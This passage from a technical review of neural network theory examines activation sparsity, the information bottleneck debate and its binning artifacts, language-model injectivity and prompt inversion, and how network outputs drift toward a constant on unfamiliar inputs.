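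Li and colleagues measured how often each neuron in the first block of a trained T5 was active across about 410,000 tokens. Every neuron was active at least occasionally, and about 93.5 percent were active on less than a tenth of the tokens. The low average therefore arises because different inputs activate different small groups of neurons, not because a few neurons are always active and the rest never are. The accounts of low-rank weights did not explain this pattern.

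Larger models had a smaller share of active neurons. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1 percent of their neurons active. But when Li and colleagues widened the blocks, the *number* of active neurons rose even as the percentage fell. Larger models are therefore sparser only as a percentage, which falls partly because the total number of neurons is larger.

The share of T5's neurons that are active also depends heavily on how the model was trained. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained their own T5-Base with ReLU on a subset of the same text collection and found that about 30 percent of its neurons were active, eleven times the earlier figure. Their image classifiers were closer to the earlier results, with 4 to 9 percent of neurons active on test images. They trained each model only once,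 so it isn't clear how much these numbers would vary between runs.

### Do the data cause the sparsity?

If natural data have sparse descriptions, a network might become sparse simply by learning them. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the structure from the training data of an image classifier:

- With random labels on half or 70 percent of the images, fewer neurons were active than with correct labels. When all labels were random, the early layers became sparser and the later ones denser.
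- When every image consisted of random pixels, the first four layers became sparser and the last few denser. In this experiment and the one with random labels, every layer still had fewer than 10 percent of its neurons active.
- With an endless supply of random images and random labels, so that the network never saw the same example twice, the middle layers had about 10 to 20 percent of their neurons active.

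In the last experiment, the images carried no information about the labels, so the best a network could do was give the same probabilities for every image. Even so, most of the network's neurons became inactive. Low activity is therefore weak evidence that a network has found sparse features in its data.

Peng and colleagues conclude from such experiments that the data doesn't cause activation sparsity. This is a little too strong, since changing the data did change how many neurons were active, sometimes considerably. Li and colleagues say only that labels, images and the capacity to fit the data can't fully explain the sparsity, and they suggest that the training process contributes.

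### Models that never output zero

All of these measurements count the exact zeros that ReLU produces. Li and colleagues had to put ReLU into their image classifier in place of its usual, smoother activation function to be able to count them. Most recent language models don't use ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common design is now SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. It computes

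$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big((W_{\text{up}}x)\odot \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is −0.27 at $z=-1$ and −0.03 at $z=-5$, so a strongly negative input makes a neuron quiet without silencing it. Engineers have tried to get exact zeros back by returning to ReLU or keeping only the largest activations, but *Spark Transformer* notes that these changes often make the model worse, larger or harder to train.

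Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much activity a model can do without. For each activation vector, they kept the largest entries that together make up a fraction $p$ of the sum of absolute values, and set the rest to zero. They lowered $p$ until average accuracy on a set of tasks had dropped by 1 percent. The share of entries that are zero at that point is the *critical sparsity*.

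In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models tested, critical sparsity tended to rise with model size. It was highest for the product of the two branches in the formula above. LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked words over several passes, tolerated the removal of 57 or 68 percent of entries on average, depending on which vectors the entries came from. This was more than Llama models of similar size tolerated.

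Szatkowski and colleagues call this functional sparsity and consider it a universal property of large language models. But a vector doesn't have to be sparse for its smaller entries to be removable. In a long vector of independent Gaussian noise, the half of the entries with the largest magnitudes holds 80 percent of the sum of absolute values and 93 percent of the sum of squares, so removing the other half changes the vector fairly little. This is consistent with one of their own results, that the input to the feed-forward block, which hasn't yet passed through the block's activation function, tolerated about as much removal as the output of the gate.

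Critical sparsity also can't show that training made the activations sparser, because an untrained model has no accuracy to lose. It does show that larger models depend less on their weaker activations. This could be because their activity is more concentrated or because they have more redundancy, and these measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Some recent models are sparse by design. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses 8 of them for each token. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the activations within individual experts had about the same critical sparsity as those of ordinary models.

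### Why might training switch neurons off?

The simplest proposed mechanism acts at the very start of training. Suppose the last hidden layer has activations $a_j$, the output is $\sum_j a_j v_j$, and the loss is half the squared distance to a target $y$. For an active neuron $i$, the derivative of the loss with respect to its input $p_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = \|v_i\|^2 a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\langle v_i, v_j\rangle - \langle v_i, y\rangle.$$

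At initialization, the output vectors $v_j$ are random, have mean zero and are independent of one another and of the target. The last two terms therefore average to zero, while the first is positive, so gradient descent lowers the activation on average. Intuitively, a neuron with a random output vector only adds noise to the output, so lowering its activation reduces the noise. Li and colleagues prove the result for squared error and cross-entropy.

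Lowering a neuron's activations can make it output zero on some inputs while it stays active on others. Suppose the input to a neuron's ReLU is 3 on one example and 0.5 on another. If training lowers the neuron's offset by 1, it stays active on the first example but outputs zero on the second. It then receives no gradient from the second example, so that example can't make the neuron active again. If this happens across many neurons and examples, it could produce the observed pattern.

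The theorem covers only the last layer at the first training step. After that step, the output vectors depend on the targets, and the last term no longer averages to zero. Activity in T5 fell early in training and then stayed roughly stable, which is consistent with this limited result.

#### Noise from large steps

A second mechanism can act throughout training. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, so each step contains random error, or noise. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, observed that with the large step sizes commonly used in practice, the weights can jump between the sides of a valley in the loss instead of settling at the bottom. The loss stops falling for a while, but the noise keeps moving the weights towards sparse solutions. The representations became sparser the longer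 the step size stayed large.

A model with a single effective weight $w = u^2$ shows how noise without any preferred direction can shrink weights toward zero. The gradient with respect to $u$ is proportional to $u$, so a random error in the gradient multiplies $u$ by a random factor. Suppose the factor alternates between 1.2 and 0.8. Each pair of steps then multiplies $u$ by 0.96, and after 50 pairs $u$ is at 13 percent of its starting value and $w$ at 1.7 percent. If fitting the data requires the weight, its decline raises the loss and the gradient restores it, but nothing restores a weight that isn't required.

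The theory covers simple models, such as the diagonal networks described earlier, where "sparse" means that the network ignores the same coordinates on every input. Experiments support extending the theory to deep networks, where different inputs should activate different neurons, but this extension is still a conjecture.

#### Flat minima

Peng and colleagues wanted an explanation that holds for deep networks at every step of ordinary training. Theirs starts from an exact identity, which is easy to derive for a feed-forward block that processes one token. The gradient of the loss with respect to $k_j$, the input weights of neuron $j$, is $\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j}x$ if the neuron is active and zero otherwise. If $n$ neurons are active and $g^2$ is the average of $(\partial \ell/\partial a_j)^2$ over them, then

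$$\sum_j \Big\|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial k_j}\Big\|^2 = n\,\|x\|^2 g^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\sum_j \|\partial \ell/\partial k_j\|^2}{\|x\|^2 g^2}.$$

With cross-entropy loss, the numerator's average over the training set equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues for these weights plus a second curvature term. A flatter minimum therefore has a smaller numerator and, if the denominator stays fixed, fewer active neurons. A similar identity holds for blocks that process many tokens, but the curvature is that of a hypothetical network with a separate copy of the weights for each token.

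The identity holds for every ReLU network at every moment, including dense and untrained ones, so it can't explain on its own why activity falls. When Peng and colleagues tracked the numerator and denominator in image classifiers, both rose during training, but the denominator rose faster. If the numerator doubles while the denominator grows tenfold, the number of active neurons drops to a fifth even though the curvature has increased. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for these changes. Late in training on ImageNet, the trend reversed and activity became denser again.

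The identity has been more useful as a guide to making networks sparser. Peng and colleagues kept the inputs to the feed-forward blocks large, gave each token position its own offset to increase the gradient noise, and replaced ReLU with a function whose slope grows with its input. Together, these changes cut the share of active neurons during training from 10.4 to 4.6 percent in an ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and from 30 to 15 percent in T5-Base. Since one of the changes was a new activation function, the experiment isn't a clean test of whether flatness caused the extra sparsity.

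Another of their experiments suggests that training favours neurons that don't respond to small changes, rather than zero activations themselves. They trained image classifiers with an artificial activation function that is constant over an interval, like ReLU for negative inputs, but at 1.6 or −1.6 instead of zero. In most blocks, at least 70 percent of the neurons ended up on the flat stretch, where their nonzero output counts as active. With ReLU, the neurons that don't respond to small changes are the silent ones. The result agrees with the link that Chen and colleagues found between flatness and insensitivity to the input. It also means that we shouldn't expect the same sparsity from SiLU, which has no flat stretch and levels off only gradually.

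### Some training methods favour dense activity

*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how the training algorithm measures distances between weights. *Mirror flow* generalizes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. One chooses a convex function $R$. If $R$ is a sum of separate terms for the weights, each weight moves at a rate of $1/R''(\theta)$ times its gradient. With $R(\theta) = \theta^2/2$, the factor $1/R''(\theta)$ is always 1, which gives gradient flow.

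If $R$ is the *hyperbolic entropy*, the rate is $\sqrt{\theta^2+\lambda}$ for a small constant $\lambda$. Large weights then move faster than small ones, so a few weights grow larger than the rest. If $R(\theta) = |\theta|^3/3 + \lambda\theta^2/2$, the rate is $1/(2|\theta|+\lambda)$, so weights slow down as they grow and the others catch up in size.

For a two-layer network that separates two classes, Jacobs and Montúfar prove that the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of a problem that minimizes

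$$\sum_j |s_j|^{\alpha/2}$$

while classifying every example by a fixed margin. Here $s_j$ is the overall strength of neuron $j$, and $\alpha$ is 1 for the hyperbolic entropy, 2 for ordinary gradient flow and 3 for the cubic function. Suppose that one neuron of strength 1 could do the job, but four identical neurons of strength 0.25 could share it. The single neuron costs 1 in every case. The four neurons cost 2 for the hyperbolic entropy, 1 for gradient flow and 0.5 for the cubic function. Gradient flow is thus indifferent to such copies, and the other two methods favour opposite solutions.

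They confirmed this by training networks with 100 hidden neurons to imitate a network with three. The hyperbolic entropy concentrated the weights in a few neurons that matched the original three, whereas the cubic function kept many neurons in use. However, unless $\lambda$ is small, convergence time can grow exponentially with the number of weights, so in practice a network may never show the predicted bias.

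These results show that not every training algorithm favours sparse solutions. But they concern which neurons have nonzero weights, not how many respond to a given input. They also don't directly describe most large language models, whose developers use variants of the Adam optimizer.

### Is sparsity beneficial?

The best evidence that sparsity helps comes from making networks sparser than they would otherwise be. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier in which only the 128 largest activations of each feed-forward block, about 4 percent, could be nonzero. It matched the unrestricted network's 74.8 percent accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It was more accurate than the unrestricted network when 80 percent of the training images had random labels (30.8 percent against 25.4) and when the test images had added Gaussian noise (42.3 percent against 39.5). Its confidence also matched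 its accuracy slightly better. These gains are modest, and the noise was random, which is a much weaker test than perturbations chosen to fool the network.

Petrini and colleagues reported in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) that networks which learn sparse features can generalize worse than lazy networks, whose features stay nearly fixed. A two-layer ReLU network that learns features tends to rely on a limited number of neurons. Each neuron adds a kink to the function the network computes, so the function is made of flat pieces joined at the kinks. A lazy network uses a great many neurons, and their kinks combine into a smooth function. If the target is also smooth, the lazy network needs fewer examples to reach the same error. Petrini and colleagues showed this for random smooth functions on a sphere.

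They found a similar disadvantage in fully connected networks trained on images, and they link it to smoothness. Slightly deforming a photograph hardly ever changes its label, but it may change the output of a network with few features. But sparse features help when the target depends on only a few directions of the input, because the network can then ignore the rest. As in the work on mirror flow, "sparse" here means that few neurons carry weight.

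Sparsity is also not a reliable sign that a network has learned something general. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) compared networks trained on correct and on random labels. They counted a connection as significant if its weight times its incoming activation was large relative to the total input of the receiving neuron. In the second-to-last layer of a small AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, significant connections were sparsest with random labels, fairly dense in the untrained network, and in between with correct labels. They suggest that a moderate level of sparsity is healthy and that too much indicates memorization.

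The middle range is a guess based on one layer of one network, and the pattern did not hold elsewhere. In the last layer of the same network, training on random labels made the connections denser than at initialization. In InceptionV3, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, random labels also made the connections denser, while correct labels made them sparser. The comparison also has a problem, because Khaitan and Banerjee analysed the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy. A network trained on random labels performs at chance on new images throughout training, so the selected version may not have finished memorizing its data.

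### Imposed, measured and proved sparsity

Papers on this subject often cite one another's results as if they were about the same thing. The table sorts the results by type of evidence and by what is sparse.

| Type of evidence | Source | What is sparse | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed | Olshausen and Field; sparse autoencoders | Active patterns or dictionary entries per input | The penalty asks for it |
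| Imposed | Li and colleagues, keeping the 128 largest activations | Active neurons per input | Tests the benefits, not the cause |
| Measured | Li and colleagues; Peng and colleagues | Active neurons per input | ReLU only; T5 figures differ elevenfold |
| Measured | Szatkowski and colleagues | Activations that a model can do without | Dense vectors can pass the test |
| Proved | Li and colleagues | Nothing yet; activations shrink | Last layer, first step |
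| Proved | Andriushchenko and colleagues; Jacobs and Montúfar | Coordinates or neurons that carry weight | Simple models, or particular algorithms |

The strongest evidence that sparse activity can appear without a sparsity penalty comes from measurements on ReLU transformers. No existing proof covers these results, because the theorems that apply to all of training are about weights, and the one about activations applies only to a single step. For SwiGLU models, the ones in common use, there is good evidence that many activations are unnecessary, but not that training tends to make few of them active.

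## Does compression discard information about the input?

A representation can have few dimensions or few active neurons and still determine the input exactly, as with the hundred receipts placed on a line. But according to a well-known theory of deep learning, training makes networks discard much of the information about their input, and this is largely why they don't overfit. The theory started a long dispute, much of it about what its supporters had measured.

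### The information bottleneck

Suppose there are 4,096 equally likely inputs. Identifying one takes 12 yes-or-no answers, so the *entropy* $H(X)$ of the random input $X$ is 12 bits. If a representation $T$ narrows the possibilities down to 64 inputs, the remaining uncertainty $H(X|T)$ is 6 bits. The mutual information is the difference,

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X|T),$$

which is also 6 bits here. It can't increase from one layer to the next, because a layer receives the input only through the layer before it. Applying an invertible function to $T$ leaves it unchanged, however much the function rearranges the points.

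In 1999, Tishby and colleagues proposed the *information bottleneck*, which defines a good representation of $X$ for predicting a label $Y$ as one that minimizes

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term penalizes information about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. The constant $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input each bit about the label offsets.

The information bottleneck objective works less well when the input fully determines the label, as it usually does in classification. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows that trivial representations are then optimal at every trade-off between compressing the input and keeping information about the label. For example, a representation that gives the correct label half the time and a blank otherwise compresses the input as much as possible for the amount of label information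 it carries, but it isn't useful.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training approaches the bottleneck optimum even though it doesn't explicitly optimize for it. They trained small tanh networks, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, to sort 4,096 binary patterns into two classes. To estimate the mutual information, they divided tanh's output range, −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

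The networks seemed to learn in two phases. The layers gained information about the label for a few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the noise in stochastic gradient descent. After about 350 passes, the random variation in the gradients became much larger than their average, so the weights wandered almost at random among values that fit the data. They argued that this wandering erases information about the input that isn't needed to predict the label.

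Compression did not always help, even in their own experiments. When they trained on only 5 percent of the patterns, the second phase also removed a lot of information about the label.

### Saturating neurons

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* and found the same two phases. But when they replaced tanh with ReLU, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using an estimator without bins.

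Noise in the gradients did not explain the compression either. The tanh networks compressed about as much when every step used the whole training set, which removes the randomness from the gradients. And in networks that did not compress, the gradients still went from mostly signal to mostly noise. Saxe and colleagues also found no clear link between compression and generalization, since some networks generalized without compressing and some that compressed did not generalize.

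When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layer did lose information about that part, even while its information about the whole input increased. The loss happened while the network was fitting the data, without a separate compression phase.

Later measurements gave conflicting results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression with several activation functions that don't level off on both sides, but inconsistent behaviour with ReLU. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh.

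### The true value is infinite or constant

A more basic problem is that the true mutual information in these networks can't fall. Specifying a real-valued input, such as an exact brightness, takes infinitely many digits. A tanh neuron that receives this number outputs another real number, from which one could calculate every digit of the input. The mutual information is therefore infinite. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves this for continuous inputs and almost any choice of weights, if the activation function is tanh, a sigmoid or leaky ReLU.

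A representation can have infinite mutual information with an image and still lose most of it. This happens, for example, when the representation keeps one exact pixel value and drops all the others. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish networks that keep everything from networks that keep very little.

With a finite set of inputs, the mutual information between the input and a layer is finite but constant. For almost any weights, a tanh network maps the 4,096 patterns to 4,096 different points, so every layer has 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. ReLU is an exception, because two inputs that switch off every neuron in a layer produce identical activations in all later layers. ReLU networks can therefore discard information in the strict sense, even though Saxe and colleagues saw no compression in them.

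Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby knew that we learn little from mutual information when a function is deterministic, and recommended adding a little noise. Binning has a similar effect because it hides differences smaller than a bin. But Saxe and colleagues point out that neither the bins nor the noise was part of the networks. Like sharpness, the binned estimate can therefore change when we rescale the weights without changing the function. For example, if we make one linear layer's weights ten times larger and the next layer's ten times smaller, the first layer's activations spread over ten times as many bins of the same width.

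### What the bins measure

A single neuron is enough to reproduce both phases. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, trained one tanh neuron to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. As its weight $w$ grew, its offset stayed near $-2.3w$, so its activation was about $\tanh(w(x-2.3))$. The table applies the 30 bins of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby to this neuron:

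| $w$ | Activation for −3 | For −1 | For 1 | For 3 | Bins used | Information according to the bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.053 | −0.033 | −0.013 | 0.007 | 2 | 0.81 bits |
| 0.2 | −0.786 | −0.578 | −0.254 | 0.139 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 | −0.99995 | −0.997 | −0.862 | 0.604 | 3 | 1.5 bits |
| 5 | −1 + 2×10⁻²³ | −1 + 9×10⁻¹⁵ | −1 + 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.998 | 2 | 0.81 bits |

The binned estimate rises and then falls, but the four activations differ from one another in every row. Anyone who knows $w$ can recover the input from the activation $h$ as $2.3 + \mathrm{artanh}(h)/w$, so the true information is always 2 bits. The distances between the points do change, and the estimate drops when points in the same class move close enough to share a bin.

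On a computer, rounding can eventually cause an actual loss of information. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first two activations in the last row both round to exactly −1.

Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information meaningful by adding noise, a small random number, to the output of every hidden neuron during both training and use. The mutual information then depends on how many groups of points can still be told apart despite the noise. Moderate noise hardly affected performance. A convolutional network made about 50 errors on the MNIST validation images without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

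In a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh network, information about the input rose, then fell when the representations of each class drew together into clusters. Keeping the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevents most neurons from saturating (reaching the flat ends of tanh), eliminated both the clusters and the compression. This network's test accuracy was 98 percent, compared with 97 percent for the network that compressed. A linear version of the network also formed clusters and lost information, so saturation isn't the only cause of compression.

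In the original network without noise, the binned estimate also tracked clustering. As Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimate's curves approached a constant 12 bits. They concluded that earlier researchers had observed a real change in geometry and mistaken it for a loss of information.

Binning is also an unreliable way to measure geometry. In an MNIST network with a layer of 128 neurons, even two bins per neuron allow $2^{128}$ combinations, and nearly all of 10,000 images had a unique combination. The binned estimate therefore showed no compression in the layer, although the distances between images showed that the classes had clustered.

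### Low information without tight clusters

If clustering caused the loss of information in noisy networks, one might expect networks with low mutual information to have tight clusters. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues tested this in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026), using about 500 trained models that covered eight combinations of architecture and data set. The architectures ranged from small fully connected networks to a transformer. Four of the data sets contained images and one contained news articles. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs compared trained networks instead of following each one through training.

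Half of the combinations used additive noise. These networks learn how much noise to add to the representation $Z$ of each input, and they minimize

$$I(X;Z|Y) + \beta\,L,$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $I(X;Z|Y)$ is the information that $Z$ carries about the input beyond its class. The researchers varied $\beta$ from 2 to 1,000 to get networks with different amounts of information.

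The other half used *Gaussian dropout*, which multiplies activations by random factors that average 1. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) had proved that this noise makes the mutual information finite in ReLU networks, and Adilova and colleagues extended the proof to smooth functions such as tanh. They kept the amount of noise fixed and added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized tight clusters.

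To measure clustering, they used a score from research on neural collapse. For $c$ classes with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\mathrm{Var}_i$,

$$NC = \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i+\mathrm{Var}_j}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}.$$

A low score means tight, well-separated clusters. On the training data, the rank correlation between the score and the networks' information about their inputs was −0.75 with additive noise and −0.46 with dropout, so networks with tighter clusters tended to have more information about their inputs.

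Among the dropout networks, the correlation varied from −0.54 for a set trained on CIFAR-100 to 0.27 and 0.37 for two sets of VGG11 networks that differed in one setting of the clustering term. Adilova and colleagues suspect that both quantities depend on how well a network generalizes, since the three sets ranged from underfitting to overfitting. But the VGG11 sets also differed from the CIFAR-100 set in architecture and data, so this remains a conjecture.

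Their toy model explains how the sign can change. Each class has a centre in a plane. The encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation, places the inputs of a class around its centre with variance $\sigma_z^2$ in each direction, and then adds noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The information about the input beyond its class is

$$I(X;Z|Y) = \log\left(1+\frac{\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right).$$

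The width of the clusters depends on the sum of the two variances, but the information depends on their ratio:

| Spread $\sigma_z^2$ | Noise $\sigma_n^2$ | Total variance per direction | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.014 bits |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.014 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 6.7 bits |

Adding noise or reducing the spread in the first row can lower the information to 0.014 bits, but only reducing the spread makes the clusters tighter. The last two rows have equally tight clusters but very different amounts of information. Goldfeld and colleagues kept the noise fixed while training changed the spread, so information fell as clusters tightened. In the networks with additive noise, a low $\beta$ encouraged more noise, which reduced the information about the inputs and scattered the points.

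The estimates of mutual information are the weakest part of the study. For the additive-noise networks, Adilova and colleagues used an upper bound. For the dropout networks, they subtracted one estimated entropy from another, and both estimates tend to be too high. They acknowledge that a different estimator might change the results. Many of the networks also had unusual training objectives, so the correlations may not hold for networks trained in the usual way. But the toy model doesn't depend on any estimates, and it is enough to show that neither kind of compression implies the other.

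### Do language models forget their prompts?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a transformer that predicts each token from the ones before it maps different prompts to different last-token representations. This means the mapping is *injective*, so in the strict sense it loses no information about the prompt. The result holds both before training and after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

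The proof has three steps:

- For any two prompts, the squared distance between their representations is an *analytic* function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
- It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have no chance of producing a collision.
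- A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

The result holds for all prompts up to a given length at once, since there are finitely many of them. It requires exact arithmetic and analytic activation functions, which include SiLU but not ReLU.

A transformer can keep inputs from a restricted set distinct even though some of its parts, such as the layers that rescale activations to a standard size, map different vectors to the same one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models are invertible only on such a set, not on arbitrary inputs. A simple example is the function $x + \sqrt{2}\,y$, which maps the whole plane to a line and so sends infinitely many points to each number. But it never sends two points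 with *whole-number* coordinates to the same number, so those points are recoverable even though the dimension falls from two to one.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models. They found none among the last-token representations of 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. Representation vectors in this model also get longer with depth, so the larger distances don't necessarily mean that prompts become easier to tell apart.

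Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the observed activations at the first position, then does the same for each later position. It exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small. The algorithm needs the activations at every position. Those at the last position alone should be enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

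### Differences too small to use

Injectivity guarantees that different inputs have different representations, but it does not guarantee a minimum distance between those representations. In the whole-number example, the points (1393, 0) and (0, 985) land only about 0.0004 apart. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their algorithm tolerates errors in the activations as long as each error is less than half the smallest distance between the representations of any two candidate tokens. If these representations are very close together, even slight noise can exceed this limit.

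The distance between two inputs' representations limits how differently the rest of the network can treat them. Suppose a classifier has mapped two photographs of dogs to points $10^{-6}$ apart, and its remaining layers can increase distances by a factor of at most 100. Its outputs for the two photographs are then almost identical, differing by at most $10^{-4}$. Someone who could read the activations precisely enough could still tell which photograph it was. Rounding the activations to 16 bits could erase the difference, because neighbouring 16-bit numbers just above 1 are at least about 0.001 apart.

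A network can therefore compress its inputs strongly in the geometric sense and still be injective. It can preserve every difference between inputs but be unable to use most of those differences. Whether it can respond differently to an unfamiliar input depends on how far that input's representation is from those of familiar inputs, relative to the noise, and on how much the later layers can amplify the difference.

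## What happens inside a network as inputs depart from its training data?

A layer with an approximately low-rank weight matrix passes on the part of its input that lies along a few directions and weakens the rest. Training inputs lose little, because the layer learned those directions from them, but an unfamiliar input may lose much more. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that this difference explains why a network's outputs drift towards one particular constant as inputs move away from the training data.

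That constant is the output that would minimize the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

With cross-entropy loss, $f^*$ assigns each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which is 0.1 for each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With squared error, $f^*$ is the average training target. With Gaussian negative log-likelihood, a loss for networks that predict both a mean and a spread, $f^*$ is the mean and spread of all the training targets.

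### How the signal fades

The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. The main directions of a layer's weight matrix $W$ and the layer's representations $\phi$ of training inputs share a low-dimensional subspace.
2. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies less within this subspace, so $W\phi$ is smaller.
3. Later layers weaken the signal further.
4. The biases (the offsets that each layer adds) are the same for every input, so they increasingly determine the activations.
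5. The output that the biases produce on their own is close to $f^*$.

Kang and colleagues checked these steps on a small MNIST network with rotated digits and on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with noisy photographs. More rotation or noise reduced both the average of $\|W\phi\|^2$ in the later layers and the share of $\|\phi\|^2$ that lay along the main directions of $W$. When they set the signal to zero at a late layer and kept only the biases, the output closely matched $f^*$. They found similar trends in a larger ResNet trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with and without layers that normalize activations.

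*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy place unfamiliar inputs closer to the origin of the feature space than familiar ones.

For example, suppose that 80 percent of a classifier's training images are dogs and 20 percent are cats. The classifier turns scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. Its biases alone put "dog" ahead by $\log 4 = 1.39$, which gives probabilities of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". An ordinary photograph of a cat adds 6 to the score for "cat", raising its probability to 0.99. Suppose that an unfamiliar drawing of a cat initially produces an equally strong signal, but the signal loses half its squared norm at each of four layers. The table shows what the output would be if the signal stopped shrinking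 after each layer.

| Layers with loss | Squared norm left | Norm left | Signal for "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.71 | 4.24 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.35 | 2.12 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.53 |

A fifth such layer would lower the probability to 0.42, so the network would classify the drawing as a dog. With more layers, the probability would approach 0.2.

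The signal keeps shrinking from layer to layer only if each layer weakens something that the previous layer let through. Low rank alone doesn't cause this, because if every layer kept exactly the same few directions, whatever survived the first layer would pass through the others undiminished. The repeated loss can happen when the signal lies along directions that every layer weakens without removing, or when the ReLUs move part of it out of the next layer's main directions.

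### How general is the drift?

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets, seven of images and one of product reviews, using the three losses above. They tested the networks on shifted versions of the data, such as blurred faces, sketches, clip art, skin images from other countries and reviews by other users. To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the shifted data from the training data. Their score is the average probability the classifier gave to the correct answer on the shifted data, which is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly.

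For all three losses, the outputs moved closer to $f^*$ as the score rose. A general shrinking of the outputs can't explain this, because networks that predicted a spread predicted a larger one on shifted inputs.

The score is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. If the test set contained only the red cars from the training set, the simple classifier could easily recognize it, even though the network had seen every image. For the product reviews, the researchers also kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average output towards $f^*$.

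The drift can be useful if $f^*$ is a cautious answer. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each action on CIFAR-10. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over all images, the reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is the best choice if the image is ignored. As the images became noisier, the network's predictions approached these averages and it abstained more often.

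The supporting theorem covers a narrow setting: deep, wide ReLU networks without biases, trained in infinitely small steps to separate two classes of inputs with norms of at most 1. In such networks, each layer's weights have approximately rank 1. If the average size of an unfamiliar representation along a layer's one important direction is at most $\epsilon$, the average size of the output is at most of the order of

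$$C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\tfrac{L+1}{L}}\right),$$

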